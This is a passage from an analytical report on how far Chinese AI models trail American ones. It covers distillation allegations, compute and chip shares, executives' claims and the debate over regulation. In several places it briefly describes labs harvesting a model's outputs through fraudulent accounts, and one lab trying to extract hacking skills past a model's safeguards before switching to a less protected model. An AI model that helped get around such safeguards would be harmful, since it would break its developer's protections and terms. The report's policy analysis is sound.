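The companies have said little. None of the three labs accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

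China's commerce ministry has given the fullest reply to the allegations. It called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies do distil their own models to make smaller ones, but Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms, which the ministry's point about common practice does not address.

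Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made a more specific objection about dates in a sarcastic post quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." The post put Fable 5's release only 15 days before Kimi K3's, but the interval was 37 days by scaling01's dating, which is still very short. The machine-learning researcher Lambert also concluded, in *How distillation is used today*, that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

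Anthropic's findings give little support to the three agencies' statement that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The company attributed the campaigns it had detected since February to labs seeking its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable that it described was by Z.ai, which gave up.

The agencies also made at least one mistake about DeepSeek. They listed GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, seven months after R1. The agencies may have confused the original models with later versions. Anthropic's evidence is more detailed, because the company can see the traffic and the accounts. But Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. The claim that Chinese labs have copied from Claude on a large scale seems well supported,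 but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they gained.

### How much does copying help?

To estimate the gain from distillation, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points to an experiment in which DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9%. A model trained this way can therefore recover much of the original's ability on a narrow test, but a very small one recovers much less.

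Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a lab reach a broad set of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. If so, the public scores of Chinese models overstate their general ability, and the gap in months again understates the American lead.

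Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking. Distillation is most useful at the start of the later stages of training, when a lab gives a model its first examples of reasoning in a new field. After that, the lab has to do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. As labs spend more on this stage, the examples taken from another model account for less of the result. The strongest model also isn't always the best one to distill from.

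Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise doubts that Chinese labs would slow down much if they lost access. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, but they fit how the models are trained better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the strategy.

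Copying can keep a follower close without putting it in front. The leader has to release a model before anyone can collect its outputs, and the follower then has to train on them. If copying were its only source of progress, its lag could never fall below

L_min = time to collect outputs + time to train and release

A lab can start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Training on the outputs takes longer. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new run takes, and the leader moves further ahead in that time.

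This limit applies only to pure copying. A lab can learn from several teachers, add its own reinforcement learning and outperform any one of them at some tasks. Chinese labs have also produced important ideas of their own, including DeepSeek's methods for reducing memory use and the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI accepts that catching up makes it easier to overtake later with an original advance. But it doubts that labs with less compute will make such advances faster, because testing new ideas uses a lot of compute and the richest labs can pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google developed most of the ideas behind today's models.

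Abilities that a Chinese model gained through distillation count as much as any others in measuring how far behind it is on the day of the test. Their source matters for forecasts, though, because a four-month lag that depends on access to American models could grow if that access ended. On Lambert's and Beren's accounts, it would not grow by much.

### Chips and training runs

China's disadvantage in compute is much larger than its lag in models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The share owned by Chinese companies is about half the share that Epoch AI estimates is located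 in China. Counts of purchases probably miss many smuggled chips, which may explain part of the difference.

Individual labs differ as widely in compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations and, more speculatively, that training OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25. Since then, the gap in training compute between the two countries has grown, though not dramatically.

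A ratio like this can be expressed as time if one assumes a rate of growth. If one lab has G times as much compute as another, and its compute multiplies by g each year, the second lab has as much as the first had

T = ln G / ln g

years earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. A lab with a tenth as much is therefore ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years behind, or about 20 months. That Chinese models are nevertheless only about four months behind suggests that their developers get far more out of each chip, through a mixture of invention, imitation and distillation.

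Chinese-made chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia because it makes fewer and less powerful chips. The world's newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025. If Nvidia's output grew at that rate, Huawei's would be a little over three years behind. Huawei plans to make more powerful chips, link more of them into single systems and improve its software, but Somala and Bye think export controls will keep it from catching up by 2030.

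Within China, Huawei looks much stronger. Its chief, Eric Xu, said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that both companies were likely to expand their share. But Nvidia has been retreating from the Chinese market, so Huawei could lead that market and still supply only a small part of what Chinese labs want.

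Those labs also buy Nvidia chips that Washington permits, use smuggled ones, and rent chips in other countries. The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) describes sales to firms in Singapore and Malaysia that either smuggled the chips into China or installed them in data centres where Chinese companies could rent them. A rented chip in Malaysia is neither in China nor Chinese-owned, so both of Epoch AI's shares understate the compute that Chinese labs can use.

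Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argued in November 2026 that China's best models all used chips that were smuggled, accessed remotely or sold with Trump's permission. The Ringer quotes him as saying that "there's never been a Chinese AI model trained on Chinese chips".

The first claim is false if taken literally. In 2025 Huawei's engineers reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of the company's Ascend chips. But Pangu Ultra was not one of China's leading models, so it does not refute the second claim. That claim is plausible because Huawei produces so few chips, and it fits Kratsios's allegation, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. Outsiders cannot confirm it for every leading model, though. Domestic chips can also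 help indirectly by running models for customers, which leaves the Nvidia chips for training.

Buchanan put the Chinese lag at eight to ten months, longer than most estimates for late 2026. If Buchanan is right about the chips, the lag depends partly on how well the United States enforces its rules.

### Price and users

Many customers do not need the best model. A business that wants to sort documents or answer routine questions may prefer a cheap one that is good enough and can run on its own machines. For these customers, a four-month lead at the frontier may make no difference. Chinese labs may therefore be aiming for a different balance between ability and cost, as Epoch AI suggests.

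Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from many companies. Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter usage exaggerates their overall popularity, because most Claude users, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. Chinese models also aren't always cheaper than American ones. Kimi K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 in Artificial Analysis' tests.

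American firms use the Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes Western companies building applications on them and Western labs training their own models on the outputs. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained the base of its Inkling model independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. It could do this legally because Kimi's weights are open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. If the distillation allegations are correct, some abilities of American models have reached American developers through Chinese models.

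Sequoia is a venture capital firm and gives examples rather than a count, so the extent of this dependence is unclear. Still, it means the figure in months overstates America's advantage among developers who want a model they can modify. In December, the best American model of that kind was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

### Which leads last?

A developer's lead starts to shrink when it releases a model, because rivals learn that something is possible, can study how the model behaves and may train on its outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. When a company publishes a model's weights, it immediately loses its lead over anyone able to run them. For the same reason, China's lead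 in open models gives it little that American developers can't use.

Keeping a model private protects it better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos, which the general public cannot use. But secrecy at one company does not stop rivals from reaching the same ability another way. After Fable's safeguards frustrated Z.ai's attempts to copy its hacking skills, Z.ai turned to another American lab's top model, which its employees thought was less well protected. Ruberry reported that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. That was less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about half the time the general trend had implied.

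A lead in compute is more durable than a lead in models, which rivals can narrow by training their own models on the leading models' answers. The compute lead shrinks only if China makes, buys, rents or smuggles chips faster than American companies add them. It can also renew a lead in models, since a company with more chips can run more copies of its best AI to speed up its own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged this benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. American models could then pull further ahead even if the ratio of American to Chinese chips stayed the same.

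## What have industry leaders said about the gap, and what did they ask for?

Most people hear about the American lead from executives and officials rather than from testing bodies. These speakers often see unreleased models, sales figures or intelligence reports that outsiders don't. They also tend to bring up the gap when they want something from a government.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has talked about the gap more than almost anyone. Between September and December 2025, he said that China was nanoseconds behind, that America was well ahead, that China was going to win, and that America led by about six months in models and by generations in chips. Throughout those months, Nvidia was trying to regain a Chinese market that Huang valued at $50 billion.

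### Huang's record

Huang called the race close well before his remark about nanoseconds. In April 2025 he told a conference that China was "right behind" in models, Axios reported. King and Hordern (2025) reported at the end of that month that he had urged President Trump to change the rules for AI chip exports. In July he told Chinese state television that China's AI would keep advancing even without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs (2025). If so, export controls were costing Nvidia sales without holding China back.

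Huang made the "nanoseconds" remark in late September on BG2, a podcast hosted by technology investors. In the transcript published by Singju Post, the host Brad Gerstner suggested that Washington had forced Nvidia out of a market where it once had a 95% share, and so handed monopoly profits to Huawei. Huang replied that people had been wrong to think that China could never build AI chips, that it could not manufacture, and that it was two or three years behind. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said. "And so we've got to go compete."

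The first two items on that list concern hardware, and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China is ‘nanoseconds behind’ the US in chipmaking* treats the third as being about hardware too. But earlier in the conversation, Huang had explained why data centre owners should turn down a rival's chips even if they were free. The power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run, so owners earn most from the chips that do the most work per watt. He said Nvidia's Blackwell system had 30 times the performance of its predecessor, Hopper, and that a rival whose chips only matched Hopper could not make up the difference by charging less.

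Gerstner had asked about competitors such as Google and Broadcom, not Huawei. But if Chinese chips were nanoseconds behind Nvidia's, Huawei would have been a more dangerous competitor than any of them. Huang described Nvidia's lead to investors as one that rivals could hardly reduce, but to policymakers as nearly gone.

In late October, at an Nvidia conference in Washington, Huang said that America could lose the race but was "well ahead today". But on 5 November he told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidising energy for companies that used Chinese chips.

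Hours later, Nvidia issued a statement saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America". The company withdrew the prediction but kept the request, saying America had to win "developers worldwide", which for Nvidia includes developers in China. Combs noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* that Huang had just failed to persuade the administration to let him sell Blackwell chips there. The day before the interview, the White House press secretary had said that the United States was not interested in selling them.

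Huang gave his most careful account on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Asked about his prediction that China would win, he said, "It was a very good headline." He then went through what he called the five layers of AI. According to CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he judged them as follows:

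- Energy: China has twice as much as the United States.
- Chips: the United States is "generations ahead".
- Infrastructure: China builds much faster, while an American data centre takes about three years.
- Models: the best American ones are about six months ahead, but China is "way ahead" in open-source models.
- Applications: America risks falling behind, because its public is far more worried about AI than China's.

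Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months for 2023 to 2025, which supports the six-month estimate that Huang gave within a month after saying "nanoseconds".

He was less convincing about how long the lead in chips would last. China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, he said, while the West's was growing by 20–30%, which "doesn't take long to catch up". If one side is R times as large, and the two grow by factors of a and b a year, the smaller one catches up after

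T = ln R / ln(b/a)

years. With Somala and Bye's ratio of 25 between Nvidia's output and Huawei's, and Huang's growth rates (a = 1.25, b = 2), catching up would take nearly seven years. His figure for the West also covers every kind of chip, from cars to washing machines. New AI compute alone grew 2.7-fold in 2025, and against that rate an industry that merely doubles falls further behind each year.

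At CSIS, Huang also made light of smuggling. He said one Nvidia data-centre system weighed two tons and that smugglers would need enough of them to fill a football field, and added, "I really would love to see it."

Besides sales to China, Huang made two requests that month, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. He wanted Congress to stop states from writing their own AI rules, which he said would bring the industry to a halt, and he opposed a proposal to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. He told the CSIS audience that American companies should get "the best and first", so he accepted the principle but did not want Congress to write it into law. According to Brown (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, he met Trump and the senators on the day of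 the CSIS talk.

In November 2026 Huang resigned after reports that American intelligence suspected one of his associates of working for China. The associate used to head a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. According to Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, the suspicions are unproven, Beijing calls them a smear, and the board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security were compromised. A Straits Times columnist nevertheless discarded all of Huang's arguments about China, "whether he was wrong or right", in *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026).

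In December 2026 Huang answered questions from two House committees and then from the Senate Banking Committee. Alois (2026), in *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today*, quoted the main line of his House statement, that America is best served "when the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, repeated that line to the Senate two days later, adding that America should always get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, and that open models matter for research and safety. He gave no figure for the American lead.

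A year to the day after the joke about the football field, Huang's tone on smuggling had changed completely. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chairman (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) also lists an admission by Huang that advanced chip sales need strong licensing rules, but that summary comes from two chairmen who want new export laws.

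### Other American leaders

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for the opposite policy. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published in January 2025 while DeepSeek's R1 was unsettling the stock market, he wrote that the company's V3 model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. In his view, DeepSeek had cut costs at about the expected pace, so its success did not show that export controls had failed. He wanted Washington to tighten them because he thought millions of chips would let China catch up.

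A year later, at Davos, Amodei said that America was many years ahead in making chips. He compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia, whose sales plans he was criticizing, had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2025 that it was hard to say how far ahead American models were, but that the lead was not long. He asked for faster construction of power plants and data centres. He also warned against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model, although two years earlier he had proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. In August 2025 he told reporters that he doubted export controls would work, because China could build its own chip factories or find other ways round them.

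Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind. He added that Chinese labs had yet to show they could produce something new beyond the frontier. He made no request based on this estimate.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Bloomberg in July 2024 that it was unrealistic to aim for a lead of five or ten years. He thought America could hope to stay six to eight months ahead indefinitely. This was a goal, not an estimate of the current lead, and it suited Meta's strategy at the time of giving away its Llama models, which critics worried would benefit China. If America could never be more than a few months ahead, secrecy would protect little, and a law against publishing model weights would mostly hurt American developers.

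Two Trump administration officials gave opposite impressions of the gap within four months. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind and Chinese chip designs up to two years. He was arguing against strict limits on American chip exports because he feared they would leave foreign markets to Huawei. That autumn, after CAISI's first tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

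Sacks and Lutnick agreed about chips. In July 2025 Lutnick defended sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, arguing that it was only America's fourth-best chip and that Chinese developers who used it would stay dependent on American technology. The administration thus described China as close when it wanted to sell chips and as far behind when it wanted to discourage customers from using Chinese models. Both descriptions can be partly right, since Sacks measured the gap in months and Lutnick in test scores, but neither man gave the public a full account of it.

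### Chinese executives

Some Chinese executives have said that the gap is small. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, told Reuters in March 2025 that China had once been six to nine months behind in everything, but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in certain areas. His company had begun selling businesses a platform for using DeepSeek's models.

Others have been much gloomier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that people usually put China one or two years behind, but that the real gap was between original work and imitation. He also said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind America's and that Americans had exaggerated the company's achievements.

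At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening, even though some people thought the latest open models had put China ahead. Z.ai's shares had started trading in Hong Kong only two days earlier, which gave him a reason to sound confident. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American labs could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers.

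| Speaker | Date | Size of gap claimed | Stake | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2024 | Six to eight months, as a goal | Was giving its models away | Freedom to publish open models |
| Liang, DeepSeek | July 2024 | One or two years, as the usual view | Short of advanced chips | None, but blamed the chip ban |
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | Seven to ten months, for DeepSeek V3 | Competes with DeepSeek | Tighter export controls |
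| Lee, 01.AI | March 2025 | Three months in some core technologies | Sells services built on Chinese models | None |
| Altman, OpenAI | May 2025 | Not long | Needs power and data centres | Faster building, no approval before release |
| Sacks, White House | June 2025 | Three to six months in models, up to two years in chip design | Official and venture capitalist | Fewer limits on chip exports |
| Ren, Huawei | June 2025 | One generation in chips | Sells China's main AI chips | None |
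| Huang, Nvidia | September 2025 | "Nanoseconds", in a discussion of chips | Chinese market worth $50 billion | Chip sales to China |
| Lutnick, Commerce | Autumn 2025 | "Trailing far behind" | Official who oversees export controls | Avoidance of Chinese models |
| Huang, Nvidia | 5 November 2025 | China will win, then "nanoseconds" | As above | Chip sales, fewer state rules |
| Huang, Nvidia | 3 December 2025 | Six months in models, generations in chips | As above | Chip sales, more energy, fewer state rules |
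| Tang, Z.ai | January 2026 | Possibly widening | Newly listed company | None |
| Lin, Alibaba | January 2026 | At most a 20% chance of overtaking in three to five years | Short of compute | None |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | "A matter of months" | Google sells rival models and chips | None |
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Many years in chipmaking | As above, with Nvidia as an investor | No H200 sales to China |
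| Huang, Nvidia | December 2026 | No figure | As above | American chips worldwide, support for open models |

### Do the estimates follow the speakers' interests?

In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of lying repeatedly "to justify his chip sales to China". Her accusation covers more than his statements about the gap, and proving it would take an investigation into what he knew at the time. But one can test the milder claim that people choose whatever estimate of the gap suits their business.

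Several leaders' views of the gap matched their business interests or policy work. Huang called China's chips nearly equal to America's while asking to sell chips there. Zuckerberg thought a long lead was impossible while Meta was publishing its models. Lee, who was selling services based on Chinese models, thought highly of them. Amodei played down a competitor that was alarming investors. Ben Buchanan, who gave one of the longer estimates of the lead, at eight to ten months, had advised the Biden White House while it was building up the export controls.

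Self-interest doesn't explain Tang's and Lin's statements well, because their employers wanted customers and investors to believe in Chinese models. Nor does it easily explain Ren's, since he was criticising his own product. A sceptic could still find motives: Ren may have hoped to persuade Washington that Huawei was no threat, and Lin may have wanted more chips from Alibaba. But if "we are ahead" and "we are behind" both count as self-serving, the theory fits anything a leader might say and can't predict what they will say.

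Huang's statements also count against the theory. His commercial interest in the Chinese market hardly changed in the autumn of 2025, but his description of the American position went from "well ahead" to certain defeat in about a week. His audience and the day's news from Washington explain those swings better than Nvidia's finances do.

Speakers who estimated how far Chinese models trailed American ones gave fairly similar figures. Huang said six months, Sacks three to six, and Amodei seven to ten. They were speaking at different times about different models, and all three estimates fall largely within the range that Epoch AI measured. According to Croucher, Kyle Chan of Brookings, who was not selling chips or models, told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were behind by "several months or more".

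Speakers' interests seem to have had more influence on which lead they talked about. Someone who wants to sell chips to China can point to its energy, engineers and open models, while someone who wants to stop the sales can point to chip factories. Speakers also gain from being vague, because nobody can check "nanoseconds" or "far behind", whereas "six months" might turn out to be wrong.

By the winter of 2025–26, Huang and Amodei both put China months behind in models and far behind in chips, but they disagreed about what would happen if Nvidia sold chips to China. Huang expected sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and to fund more American research. He thought a ban would push China to build a complete set of its own technology and export it. Amodei expected China to use the chips to catch up. Showing that one of them stands to gain doesn't settle who is right.

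### What a motive can tell us

On the BG2 podcast, Gerstner told Huang that sceptics thought he just wanted to sell more chips. Huang replied that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". He was logically right, because the truth of a claim about China's models depends on what those models can do, not on who makes the claim.

A motive does affect how much we learn from hearing the claim. Suppose someone says that the gap is small. Bayes' rule gives the odds that this is true after hearing it:

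odds after = odds before × P(says it | true) / P(says it | false)

Suppose a chip seller would make a claim about the gap 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. (All the probabilities here are only illustrative.) The ratio is about 1.2, so a listener who thought the claim 50% likely to be true should move to about 54% after hearing it. Now suppose the founder of a Chinese AI company says that the gap is growing, and that he would admit this 40% of the time if it were true but say it only 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 4, so the same listener should move from 50% to 80%.

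Huang has something to sell, so his statement that the gap is small is weak evidence, but it isn't evidence that the gap is large. It would be only if he were more likely to call the gap small when it was large. The Straits Times columnist made a related mistake. The allegations about Huang's associate may be a reason to give Huang's word less weight, but they don't affect Epoch AI's measurements or the number of chips Huawei makes.

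Leaders with a stake in the debate also have useful knowledge. Huang has done business in China for decades, Amodei and Altman know what their unreleased models can do, and Lin knew how much compute his team could spare. Checking how their past claims have held up is more useful than ignoring them. Huang's six-month figure held up well, but his assurances about smuggling did not. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that he once said he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. That error favoured Nvidia, which is a good reason to want independent evidence when he says chip sales are safe.

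### Companies as power brokers

These executives also influence the size of the gap. *When the chips are down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors, April 2026) discusses technology firms as power brokers. Nvidia is an obvious example, because China's access to compute depends partly on what Huang can persuade two governments to allow. Combs credits him with getting Trump to loosen some restrictions on chips. A forecast from someone in that position can affect whether it comes true. The gap may shrink if Washington believes that controls are useless and drops them, since Chinese labs would then get more chips, but it may grow if a warning that China will win leads America to build more power stations.

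Nvidia's influence has limits. Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia might be the first company in history "banned on both sides". The administration refused to let it sell Blackwell chips to China in 2025, and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the weaker chips that Washington allowed.

Gerstner said on BG2 that President Trump called it a coin flip whether Huang or his opponents were right about selling to China, and that Trump agreed to the sales once Nvidia offered the US Treasury 15% as a hedge.

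## Which policies has a small lead been used to justify?

Americans have cited their small lead over China as a reason to regulate AI less, to sell chips to China, to refuse to sell them, to keep Chinese models out of American companies, and to build more power stations. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 seemed to cut the lead from months to weeks, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that many in Washington saw three open questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad. None of these can be decided from the size of the lead alone. Each policy also depends on another premise, which its supporters often leave unstated.

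| "The lead is small, so the United States should..." | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| regulate AI less | Rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, by enough to matter |
| regulate AI anyway | Rivals will soon match whatever speed gains, while the harm from unsafe AI could last |
| sell chips to China | China would otherwise soon make good substitutes, and buyers would stay dependent |
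| withhold chips from China | Chinese labs are short of compute and can't get enough elsewhere |
| restrict Chinese models at home | Using them would cost Americans more in risk than it saves in money |
| spend public money on data centres and power | More compute would lengthen the lead, and private investors would not build enough |

### Regulation

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump issued an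 executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same case in September 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress. He told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters that America would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies "can self-regulate" (Reuters 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

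Johnson is right about a long moratorium that binds only American companies. If they stopped and Chinese labs kept up their pace, a four-month lead would last about four months. But he added that companies should slow down if they want to, and a voluntary slowdown loses as much time as a compulsory one. His argument also doesn't apply to rules that let the work continue, such as a requirement to publish test results.

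Chinese commentators noticed that both American camps started from the same fear. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted the industry analyst Ma Jihua as saying of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." This reading is hostile but has some basis, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with requests for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

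### How many weeks would a rule cost?

Rules can cost time in two ways. A company may have to wait before each release, or its research may slow down because compliance takes up staff and computers. Suppose American rules add a wait of d_US months and slow research by a fraction s_US, while Chinese rules add d_China and s_China. After T months, a lead of L₀ becomes

L(T) = L₀ − (d_US − d_China) − (s_US − s_China) × T

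A delay shortens the lead once, while slower research keeps shortening it. The table applies the formula to a four-month lead, assuming the rules bind only American companies.

| Illustrative rule | American lead after one year |
|---|---|
| Two-week test before each release | 3.5 months |
| 5% slower research | 3.4 months, falling to zero after nearly seven years |
| Three-month review before each release | 1 month |
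| Six-month halt to all development | China ahead by 2 months |
| Review as long as the one for new American drugs (9.9 months) | China ahead by about 6 months |

These figures probably overstate the loss from waiting. A company can keep using a model internally while regulators test it, so its own research need not stop. Chinese labs that learn from American models would also have to wait longer for new ones.

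The rules that American states have passed resemble those at the top of the table more than those at the bottom. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. Developers don't need approval before a release, so the law delays each one by roughly the time it takes to write the report.

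Chinese companies face delays too. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before a company offers generative AI to the public. Abiri notes that this requirement delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot by about six months, although most leading models later passed within weeks. If Chinese companies wait three weeks, a three-week wait for American companies does not shrink the American lead. However, the Chinese rules apply to public products rather than research, and they largely concern political content.

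### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri's article, which first appeared in August 2025, is the fullest attack on the case for deregulation. He calls giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this policy makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and being first makes a country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

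Abiri argues that leads don't last, citing Stanford's figures for Arena, where the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on a well-known test of general knowledge fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers moving between companies and countries.

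The percentages are weak evidence that the lead is vanishing, because Arena's zero point is arbitrary and the best models were already close to the maximum score on the knowledge test. Abiri's claim that rivals soon match any particular advance is better supported. But a country can stay ahead even if each of its advances spreads quickly, as long as it keeps making new ones. Epoch AI found that American models had stayed ahead since 2023. Someone can therefore aim to keep a four-month lead for ten years without believing that any single model will stay unmatched for long.

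Abiri's evidence that rules are a small burden comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms try out new products under supervision, which cut approval time by 40%. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to approve outside data by 58%. Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets as early evidence on AI rules. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of growth. None of these figures measures how long a rule would delay a frontier model.

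Abiri notes that American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9, which shows that good procedures can speed up approval. But 9.9 months is more than twice the American lead in AI, so the example also helps the other side. He accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

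On security, he argues that deregulation would make it easier to launch cyberattacks and build biological weapons, and would leave governments unable to control AGI. He thinks the country that dropped its safeguards would face these dangers and gain little, because rivals would soon have the same capabilities.

The best reply is that a rule binding only one country helps the other. David Sacks made this point in January 2025, complaining that President Biden's executive order on AI had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". His answer was "Obviously not." Suppose a rule delays any country that adopts it by d months, and the American lead would otherwise be L months.

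| | China adopts the rule | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts the rule** | L | L − d |
| **United States does not** | L + d | L |

Whatever China does, the American lead is d months longer if the US drops the rule. China has the same incentive to drop it. If both countries act on that incentive, the lead is still L and neither has the rule, which is the trap Abiri's title describes. Sacks and Abiri can therefore both be right, because a country loses time if it alone keeps the rule, but neither gains time if both drop it.

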